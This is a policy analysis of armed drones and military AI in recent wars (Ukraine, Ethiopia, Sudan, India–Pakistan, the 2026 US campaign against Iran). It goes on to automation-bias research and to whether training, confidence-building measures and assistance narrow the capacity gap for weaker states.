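Ukraine began the war in 2022 with imported TB2 drones, which did well for a few months. Once Russia had organised its air defences and jamming, the TB2s rarely survived, as Calcara and colleagues would have expected. Ukraine turned to small drones that it could build itself. Rogers and Hutto report in *The drone revolution?* that it had seven drone manufacturers before the war and later more than 80.

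Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn estimate in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that Ukraine made four million uncrewed systems in 2025 and would make five to six million in 2026. Drones now cause 75 to 85 per cent of casualties in the zone around the front. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but only about 38 per cent did by 2025.

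Human pilots fly most of these drones. Some units avoid Russian jamming without any AI by steering a drone over a fibre-optic cable that trails behind it. Others use AI for the last stretch of the flight. With the TFL-1 system, a person chooses the target and the software can finish the attack if jamming cuts the link.

Ukraine is the best evidence against the claim that the gap makes wars one-sided. Plichta (2025), in *Precise mass in action*, found that Ukraine's long-range one-way drones did severe harm to Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, even though air defences could shoot them down. The Kyiv Independent reports in *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* that by 2026 the drone war had shifted in Ukraine's favour. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of the 78 square miles that Ukraine retook in five days that February, but they offer no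 comparison that separates the effect of drones from other causes.

Few importing states could repeat this. Ukraine had engineers, an old arms industry and a threat to its existence that led it to set aside normal procurement rules. It still depends on its allies' money. A deputy defence minister said in June 2026 that the industry could make 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them. Between $25 billion and $40 billion of the country's defence production capacity is idle for lack of capital.

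Scholars and soldiers still disagree about how much the war in Ukraine has changed warfare. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues that Ukraine is driving a change in how armies fight. An earlier study in War on the Rocks, *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024), called the change evolutionary. Mandle (2025) agrees and suggests that any revolution may have to wait for full autonomy. Rogers and Hutto argue that drones alone cannot win a war between two industrial armies, because both sides flood the battlefield with every technology they have. An article in Small Wars Journal adds that armies that rely on drones instead of taking ground tend to fight longer and costlier wars.

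Much of this is an argument about the word "revolution". Ukraine's record matters more to a weaker state. Ukraine has held off a much larger army for over four years, but nobody can yet say it has won.

### Sudan and Ethiopia

Rogers and Hutto think drones matter most where the two sides have little other technology, and Ethiopia is their strongest case. In late 2021 rebels from the Tigray region came within about 85 miles of Addis Ababa, and France and Britain told their citizens to leave. The government then obtained armed drones from the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Iran, probably no more than a few dozen. The rebels had none, and they supplied their advance along a single paved road. The government used remotely piloted drones to attack their trucks there, and the rebels retreated about 270 miles.

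The drones did not do this alone, because government troops and allied militias were attacking at the same time. Rogers and Hutto also considered whether the rebels were already exhausted, but thought not, because the rebels were still advancing when the government cut their supplies. That reading is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because neither side gave outsiders much access to the war.

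Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force, have fought a civil war since April 2023, and both have found foreign suppliers of drones. The army acquired Iranian Mohajer-6 drones and later Turkish ones, which helped it retake parts of the capital region. The RSF acquired Chinese-made long-range drones. Investigators have traced much of the RSF's equipment to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. In May 2025, drones struck the airport and fuel depots of Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, hundreds of kilometres from RSF territory.

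Crews steered these aircraft remotely or programmed them to fly to fixed coordinates. There is no good public evidence that software chose the targets. The imports let two forces that could not have built such drones bomb places far behind each other's lines, and did not make the war one-sided. In both Ethiopia and Sudan, the patron's support mattered more than the skill of the buyer's own engineers.

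### Armed groups

The RSF's drones are an extreme example of the threat from armed groups that worried African governments in the 2025 consultations, according to Afina. More than 65 non-state groups had drones by April 2024, according to *Non-state armed groups in the sky* (2024).

Several African cases prompted the concern. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, has dropped explosives from commercial drones on soldiers in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2023. In December 2024, Islamic State's West African branch used drones carrying grenades against a Nigerian army base. Elsewhere, Islamic State used drones to watch coalition troops around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and both the army and the rebels in Myanmar now use them heavily. LSE's *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* concludes that drones have shaped that war but not decided it.

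The Houthis in Yemen had no air force, but between 2015 and 2022 they carried out more than 350 drone strikes and about 1,000 rocket or missile attacks, many of them on targets deep inside Saudi Arabia. Rogers and Hutto argue that these attacks pushed Saudi Arabia into a truce in 2022 and then into a settlement with Iran. They cite reports that Saudi officials mainly wanted Iran to promise to stop the attacks. Seven years of failed military campaigning must also have influenced the Saudis. The Houthis also depended on Iran for the most sophisticated parts of their weapons.

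In nearly all these cases a person flew the drone or typed in its destination, so the documented danger comes from cheap aircraft, and the danger from AI is mostly a forecast. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, warned journalists that AI tools will make sophisticated operations easier for armed groups as they become simpler to use, according to UN News. The forecast is plausible, because software that can complete an attack despite jamming would defeat one of the few defences a poor army can afford. But a state without jammers or modern radars is already exposed, and it would gain more from that equipment than from its own AI.

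### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan was the hardest test of the claim about escalation. Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India accused Pakistan of orchestrating the attack, which Pakistan denies, and struck targets inside Pakistan on 7 May, according to BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026). CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?* reports that in the following days the two countries used drones against each other in battle for the first time.

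India and Pakistan both relied on foreign designs. India sent Israeli Harops against Pakistani air defences, and Pakistan sent Turkish-designed Yiha-III loitering munitions and Songar drones against airfields, ammunition depots and barracks, according to The Diplomat (2025). Amoha Basrur reports India's claim that Pakistan launched 300 to 400 drones at 36 places on 8 and 9 May. Pakistan denied an Indian account of attacks on three bases and said it had shot down 25 Indian drones.

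India also says that it used AI to choose what to hit. According to ThePrint, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni told reporters that AI had shortened the army's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, with a "human in the loop". He said the system had processed 26 years of data and was 94 per cent accurate, according to The Tribune's *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*. That figure comes from the army that used the system, and it means little unless we know what counted as a correct result. Sareen's *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia* presents the campaign as a success for home-grown Indian AI. That may be fair for the analysis software, but the best-known drones India used came from Israel.

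Some analysts think the drones made the crisis more dangerous. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India Pakistan war* argues that they made it harder for both armies to read the escalation ladder, the sequence of steps from a minor clash to all-out war. Another article in The Diplomat (2025) argues that precise weapons like these tempt each side to launch limited attacks, and the other side then retaliates.

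The order of events only partly supports that view. According to National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan shot down four Indian jets and launched its first drones that night, so the two countries were already fighting a serious air battle. On 10 May India struck three Pakistani air bases with missiles as well as drones, and a ceasefire followed the same day after American diplomacy. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) notes that the fighting went further than in earlier crises, but missiles and manned aircraft account for much of that.

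Wider research also complicates the claim. For a 2025 book, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran war games with national security professionals, surveyed experts and the public, and studied historical cases. He concluded, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), that drones make leaders readier to use force but that the confrontations often do not escalate. A government that loses a machine feels less pressure to retaliate than one that loses a pilot. For example, NATO allies typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their airspace in 2025, but not the three Russian jets they intercepted over Estonia.

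Lin-Greenberg's evidence concerns uncrewed aircraft. It does not settle what happens when software also shortens the time leaders have to decide, and he leaves open what greater autonomy would change.

### Arms races

The fighting of May 2025 will probably lead the Indian and Pakistani armies to buy more weapons, though not necessarily AI. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, loitering munitions knocked out almost no air defences, so both sides will probably turn to long-range missiles that home in on radars. After its defeat, Armenia similarly bought air-defence missiles from India and radars from France.

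Old disputes explain who arms against whom better than technology does, though technology has more influence on what each side buys. Azerbaijan outspent Armenia on its military for years before the 2020 war because it wanted to regain lost territory and could afford to try.

A very wide gap may discourage an arms race, because the weaker side has no hope of matching its rival and looks for something cheaper. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could help Taiwan make a Chinese attack slower and costlier, but only if it can buy them at a reasonable price and keep producing them. Taiwan would not be trying to match China's armed forces. It is hard to find evidence that a state has armed itself because of a neighbour's AI rather than the neighbour's missiles or intentions.

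### The pace of the war on Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is the clearest case in which AI, rather than remote piloting alone, changed how fast an army could fight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In Iran, US commanders reportedly got information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

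That is one target every 86 seconds, but the rate alone does not show that nobody checked them. If each target took a reviewer ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which seven desks staffed around the clock could do in a day. The public does not know how many reviewers there were or how long they took. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that targeting errors reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

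An importing state could not match this pace by buying software alone, because it would also need satellites, aircraft and large stocks of munitions. Yet the pace did not bring a quick victory. RFE/RL notes that the United States and Israel had expected the Islamic republic to collapse rapidly, but that Iran fought back with cheap drones of its own. Iran is weaker than its opponents but has built drones for decades, so its resistance is poor evidence of what a state with no industry could do.

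One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

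These accounts do not necessarily conflict. Software that works as designed will still propose the wrong building if its data is old, and officers who trust the software too much may not check its proposal. Planners using paper maps have also bombed the wrong building because of old data. The Pentagon's records would show whether anyone had time to notice the error and whether a slower process would have caught it.

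There is little evidence that the war changed other governments' positions. Support for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons was almost the same in October 2026 as before the war. The vote is an imperfect test, because Maven advises commanders and is not an autonomous weapon. The American and Chinese refusals in A Coruña came three weeks before the first strikes, so they do not show the war's effect. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, but the UN News report does not connect the proposal to Iran. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, sees a risk that wars will move faster than diplomacy. The steady vote fits that risk better than it fits a change in governments' positions.

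### How operators' knowledge affects their reliance on AI

Operators can err by trusting a machine too much or too little. In 2003 two accidents involving the automated systems of American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. In 1988, as Kahn and colleagues recount, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the correct identification made by the ship's computer. Both cases involved forces of the leading producer state, so producing a system does not ensure that its operators judge it well. Operators of imported systems may do worse, but direct evidence is scarce.

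The largest relevant experiment is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

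Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI. They compared this with people's background in AI, which combined familiarity, factual knowledge and practical experience.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

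People who knew nothing about AI were wary of it, people who knew a little relied on it most, and people who knew a lot relied on it least or nearly so. The differences are modest, and the figures for the highest levels of knowledge are based on few people, with only 25 participants answering both knowledge questions correctly. The measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad, so a higher figure means more reliance but not necessarily more mistakes.

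The sample included no low-capacity states. Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that had published an AI strategy and invested in AI, and eight of the nine ranked in the world's top 20 on one index of AI investment and research. The participants were also civilians, some of whom probably knew as little about AI as a conscript in a poor army, so the curve may be informative about individuals anywhere. But it cannot show what happens when the manual is in a foreign language, the supplier keeps the test results and nobody in the unit can explain an error.

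Kahn and colleagues later ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9 per cent. But both groups rejected correct advice in roughly 45 per cent of rounds.

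Besides having a military education, the cadets all attended an American academy, took the survey three years later than the civilians, and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. That adjustment cannot show whether the academy taught the cadets better judgment or selected people who already had it. An officer in an importing state who gets a week of instruction from the supplier might learn just enough to trust the system too much, which would put them near the top of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

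## Whether training and confidence-building narrow the gap

Whether training narrows the capacity gap depends on which part of the gap it addresses. UNIDIR's Women in AI Fellowship offers women diplomats a week of training in Geneva on the technical, legal and policy sides of AI, according to Opportunities for Africans. A week can do a good deal to prepare a diplomat to judge a draft text, but it may be too little for an officer who has to judge a targeting program.

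### What different kinds of help can do

Teaching officials to govern military AI adds to a state's policy capacity. Argüello lists nine abilities that states need: sharing a vocabulary, knowing law and policy, assessing systems, buying them, supervising them, working out red lines, responding to incidents, assigning responsibility, and retiring systems safely. Courses could teach much of the vocabulary and law, and much of how to buy systems and work out red lines, because these depend mainly on people who can read closely and write rules. Assessing systems, supervising them and investigating incidents also require engineers and test data. The effect of courses also fades when ministries rotate the trained staff.

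Helping states test the systems they buy improves their technical capacity to check them, and states could share the cost. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a test was worth paying for only if it cost less than 20, but a state that had to hire foreign specialists and borrow a range paid 40. Suppose 30 of that pays for the range and specialists, and 10 pays for adapting the test to one country's terrain. If buyers of the same system share the range and specialists, two pay 25 each, three pay 20 and four pay 17.50, so the test is worth paying for only if at least four states share.

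Members of a testing club would also see one another's results, which reveal where the system fails. Neighbours are the most likely to have similar terrain but also to be rivals, so a club might work better among distant states with similar climates.

Transferring the capability itself means handing over computing power, data, models or finished systems. Afina reports that officials at the 2025 consultations asked for some of this, including help with local computing capacity and data warehouses. Transfer can quickly narrow the gap in what an army can do, as Turkish drones and crews did for Azerbaijan. But it does little to help the army judge what it has received, and it can alarm neighbouring states.

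### What governments and UNIDIR offer now

Nearly everything offered so far is teaching or discussion. South Korea and the Netherlands, with regional partners, held five consultations in 2024, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. They held five more with Spain in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Most lasted two days, and UNIDIR followed four of the 2025 meetings with a day of discussion for companies, researchers and civil society.

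The vote counts in UNIDIR's procurement exercise suggest that fewer than 120 people voted across the five regions, including outside experts, although others may have attended without voting.

UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva on 17 June 2026. In the interview *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli says the centre will run training, do research, and write guidance for national AI and defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms. UNIDIR also promises to make it easier for developing countries to take part. Its website lists eight staff for the centre besides the institute's director, including a research assistant and a fellow. Neither the interview nor the website includes a budget or the number of officials the centre will train.

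Reports differ on who funds the centre. In October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that "all five major nuclear powers" had contributed. Boston 25 News took him to mean contributions to the centre, while Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg* took him to mean the institute as a whole and named Switzerland and Pakistan as supporters of the new initiative. The second reading seems more likely. UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions, and Afina names seven European governments and Microsoft as backers of its technology programme, with France the only nuclear power among them. If the United States, Russia and China do contribute, even small sums help UNIDIR appear neutral, which officials at the consultations said they wanted.

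The centre launched a forum in New York on 22 October 2026, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) lists three areas of work: voluntary guidelines for companies, the lexicon, and the misuse of AI by armed groups. UNIDIR had already presented a framework for the guidelines with the UN's human rights office in A Coruña in February, and was looking for more companies to help develop it (UNIDIR, 2026). According to Boston 25 News, Geiss was vague about what the forum itself would do. None of the projects he described would test a system on a buyer's behalf.

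The United States used to run capacity-building under its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a voluntary text from 2023. With Washington stepping back, Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the middle powers behind REAIM take over some of that work. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain could pay for courses, but they would find it harder to replace the American armed forces' experience of testing and using these systems.

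### What the Global Commission recommended

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit to turn general principles into advice. Its 18 members, led by former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun, included computer scientists, lawyers and military scholars. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), sets out three guiding principles, five core recommendations and detailed guidance for each stage of a system's life, with separate advice for states and industry. It also proposes red lines on the use of AI in nuclear decisions.

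The central idea is "responsibility by design". Developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and armed forces should do the same with the institutions that use it. This is good advice for producer states, but a state that buys a finished system does so after most design choices have been made, so it can use the idea mainly as a list of questions for the supplier.

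The commission consulted widely but unevenly. It met in North America, East Asia, Southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe, but not in Latin America, where many governments prefer prohibitions to principles. Ministries from six governments commented on drafts, and only one of the six, Kenya, is a poorer country. The others were Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain.

### Whether the consultations produced Africa's AI strategies

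The best evidence that training and confidence-building work is the series of African AI strategies from 2024 and 2025, which participants partly credited to the REAIM consultations. Afina goes further and writes that progress across the regions shows the "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue.

The timing fits that claim but also fits other explanations. The African Union adopted its continental AI strategy in June 2024, around the time of the first consultations, and several governments had been waiting for it. Interest in AI rose almost everywhere after chatbots became popular in late 2022. Egypt published its first national AI strategy in 2021, before REAIM existed.

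Governments that already cared about the subject were the most likely to take part. Kenya hosted the African consultations in both years and published a national strategy in March 2025. Hosting may have helped its officials finish the strategy, or the same officials may have pushed for both.

Comparing governments that attended the consultations with those that did not would help to separate these causes. Suppose 30 governments send officials and 20 do not. Beforehand, 6 of the 30 and 2 of the 20 have a strategy. Two years later, 18 and 8 have one. The share with a strategy has risen by 40 percentage points among those that attended and by 30 among those that did not. At most 10 points can then be due to the consultations, and some of those probably arise because the governments that attended were keener to begin with.

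National AI strategies are also the wrong thing to count, since a strategy may, like Kenya's, deal mostly with the civilian economy. Afina reports two more relevant examples. One state has created a unit within its armed forces to check that their use of AI complies with humanitarian law, and another has a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. She does not name the states or say whether the consultations contributed to either measure.

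UNIDIR could find out more cheaply. If more qualified diplomats apply for its fellowship than it has places, it could choose among them by lottery, then ask both the fellows and the rejected applicants two years later what they have done since. It could also check whether new national policies borrow wording from its guidance.

### Which confidence-building measures a weak state can use

Confidence-building measures became a regular part of diplomacy in 1975, when 35 states agreed in Helsinki to exchange information about major military activities. In 1986 they added verification, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of military data and on-site inspections. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, divides such measures into transparency, cooperation and constraint, and notes that states have agreed on constraints less often.

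In May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from every UN regional group to score possible measures for AI from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. The table gives the average scores for eight of these measures. The last column is a judgement about capacity, not part of the survey.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact | Open to a state without engineers? |
|---|---|---|---|
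| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Publish good practice on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 | Barely |
| Regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Pay for training of weapons reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 | Yes, as a recipient |
| Agree on limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | It can agree, but not check |
| Publish how the state reviews weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 | Only if it reviews them |
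| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | It can agree, but not check |
| New UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 | Yes, if it can spare a diplomat |

The differences between scores are small, and Puscas cautions that a larger group might have answered differently. Still, delegates were most willing to accept a measure that commits them to little, and they expected the most from limits on dangerous uses. Puscas suspects that a new expert group scored low partly because it worried small delegations, which already have too many meetings to attend.

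Notification is the easiest measure to use if it concerns a place and a time. A state might announce that autonomous drones will fly over a certain stretch of border for three days, and its neighbour could keep patrols away without needing engineers. Notification of new capabilities is much harder. The Vienna Document could set thresholds for exercises, such as 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, because observers can count them. An update that lets a drone choose its own target can't be counted in this way, and an importing state may not know that its supplier has installed one.

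A state with no AI can still use an incident hotline, which needs only a telephone and an officer on duty. Washington and Moscow agreed on theirs in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A state can call its neighbour to ask whether a drone overhead is an attack or a mistake. If the neighbour imported the drone, however, its duty officer may have to wait for the supplier to read the records before answering. A contract requiring the supplier to help within hours would make the hotline more useful.

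Confidence-building measures can be simple. In 2014, 21 countries with navies in and around the Pacific adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of standard signals and manoeuvres for ships that meet unexpectedly. A small patrol boat can follow it as well as an aircraft carrier can. Most navies and air forces could adopt similar signals for uncrewed craft, though the craft would need to be programmed to give and obey them.

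Published policies are just as accessible but give weaker reassurance, because a state with bad intentions can also publish a good policy. They can even do harm if they contain mistakes. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states declare their laboratories and research programmes on standard forms. Puscas describes the returns as sparse and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger and more lasting cause. A form can also be wrong because two ministries failed to talk to each other, and a rival may read the mistake as concealment. A small ministry that publishes a careless account of its military AI runs the same risk.

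Shared test methods help states without engineers the least. A method sets out which conditions to test and how to count errors, so a ministry could use it as a checklist and ask, for example, why a report leaves out night flights. But the ministry could not tell whether the report's figures were true. In the earlier example, a neighbour that caught one false report in ten was 53 per cent confident after reading a reassuring report. If a checklist helped it catch three in ten, its confidence would rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59 per cent, still far below the 90 per cent that a badly exposed state might need.

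### A warning channel for two

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" with China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Calea Europeană's *SUA propun Chinei un mecanism de alertă pentru incidentele de inteligență artificială* notes that American officials had not explained at the time what would trigger a notification or what it would contain. Four days later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a bilateral channel and hold a further exchange on AI by November, according to the White House's account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

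Other states have no part in it. They would gain if it prevented a clash between the two powers, probably more than from any training course. But many armed forces will run American or Chinese models, and if one of those models failed dangerously, the rival power might learn of it before the armed forces using the model did. An incident over the South China Sea could also concern Malaysia or the Philippines as much as the United States and China.

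Arrangements between two powers sometimes spread to other states. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for naval encounters in 1972, and Britain and several other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow. States could also set up a wider channel without waiting for the two powers. Argüello proposes a minimal package of cooperation, open to every state, that includes incident channels with named contacts and agreed procedures. She argues that these channels do not require full trust.

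### What cyber capacity-building achieved

Governments have tried much of this in cybersecurity for more than a decade. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed on voluntary measures in 2013 and extended them in 2016. They share national strategies, name contact points and consult one another to avoid misreading an incident. The UN later created a worldwide directory of contact points, which more than 100 states have joined. States can name both technical and diplomatic contacts, though a small state may name the same person for both. The UN also runs exercises for states to practise using the directory.

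Some evidence suggests that training helps within countries. In 2021 Sadie Creese, William Dutton and colleagues compared more than 70 countries and found that those with greater cybersecurity capacity had better results for internet users, even after allowing for differences such as wealth. They compared countries with different levels of capacity, not the same countries before and after training, so the study cannot show that training caused the better results. They also did not examine trust between states.

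The evidence on trust is worse. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the OSCE, which decides by consensus, and accepted the 2013 measures. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity of more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. Contact points can help a government that wants to avoid a misunderstanding, but they do not restrain one that means to attack, and the same will be true of military AI.

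### Whether help spreads weapons

The most serious objection to capacity-building is that it may arm the people it is supposed to restrain. An engineer who learns to find the errors in a target-recognition model also learns where to improve it. The danger is small with courses on the law of war and much greater with handing over models and data.

Nuclear technology offers the longest record. Under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the other parties agree to help them. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a technical cooperation programme for this, funded by voluntary contributions of roughly 90 million euros a year. The UN planned to spend less than a thousandth of that on its June 2026 meeting on military AI. Much of the agency's programme deals with cancer treatment, crops and water.

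Some civilian nuclear assistance has contributed to weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and concluded in 2009 that states receiving more peaceful assistance were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they later faced a security crisis. In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link for the International Atomic Energy Agency's assistance programme, but only for projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle. Matthew Kroenig attributes the danger to sensitive transfers, such as enrichment technology, rather than to civilian help in general.

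States that secretly want nuclear weapons have good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects, so these studies face the same problem as the African strategies. Even so, the studies support keeping training separate from transfer. They apply less directly to AI models, because a state that donors refuse can often download a model instead.

Argüello proposes adapting routines from the nuclear field to military AI. States would keep an inventory of every model, dataset and supplier involved in military functions, invite foreign colleagues to review their procedures, and rehearse their response to incidents. A ministry can start an inventory without engineers, and it can hardly supervise systems it has not listed.

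It is difficult to show that nuclear cooperation built trust. Almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and very few have tried to leave, but their security interests may explain this better than the International Atomic Energy Agency's projects do. Developing countries still complain that suppliers restrict technology they were promised. The treaty's review conferences ended without an agreed document in 2015, over the Middle East, and in 2022, over Ukraine. Neither dispute was about technical help, but years of such help did not prevent either deadlock.

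Argentina and Brazil are a better example of trust. In the 1980s both had secretive nuclear programmes, and their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear facilities. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency to inspect those facilities. Both had scientists who could understand what they saw, whereas many neighbours of an AI producer would lack such experts. Democratic governments had also replaced military rule in both countries, so the visits were not the only reason trust grew.

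### Who pays and who chooses the lessons

Capacity-building can replace dependence on suppliers with dependence on donors. With aid being cut, officials at the 2025 consultations asked which institution could deliver the training. Donors can also influence what people learn. South Korea, the Netherlands and Spain have sponsored both the consultations and the REAIM texts, and a course on "responsible use" may teach officials to accept the phrase that Mexico's delegate objected to at the UN. Microsoft supports UNIDIR's technology programme and has worked on its guidelines for companies.

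Several donors with different interests are safer than one. UNIDIR's independence gives some protection, and regional institutions would give more. Afina reports that participants from West Asia and the Middle East wanted a network of regional research centres, and that others pointed to defence universities. The African Union has a working group on AI, and the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations issued a joint statement on military AI in 2025. These bodies have less money than Western donors, but officers trained at a college in Nairobi or Manila can more easily contact their teachers after the course.

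### Whether confidence-building takes the place of law

Governments that want a ban on autonomous weapons worry that courses on responsible use, like rules on it, could make the weapons seem legitimate. But a trained reviewer can also recommend against buying a system, and a ministry without trained reviewers is poorly placed to refuse one.

The fear that voluntary measures will replace a treaty has a firmer basis. Puscas observes that states' statements on confidence-building in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons follow their wider positions. Ten governments, including Costa Rica, Nigeria and the Philippines, have stressed that it must not substitute for a binding instrument, and Pakistan argues that it can complement binding rules but not replace them. Türkiye has wanted to prioritize it, while Britain has argued that a treaty would need such measures to work. Some governments may therefore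 support confidence-building mainly because it lets them put off a treaty.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. The European measures that began in 1975 preceded a 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent, although the end of the Cold War did more than the measures to make that treaty possible. In outer space, a UN expert group agreed on a set of transparency measures in 2013. States have not since agreed on a treaty on space weapons, and Puscas describes the measures as stalled.

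A non-producer state can accept training and name a contact point while voting for a ban, and most such states have no reason to choose between the two. Their main constraint is time, because their few officials cannot work on the treaty text during a week spent in Geneva on a lexicon or a code of conduct.
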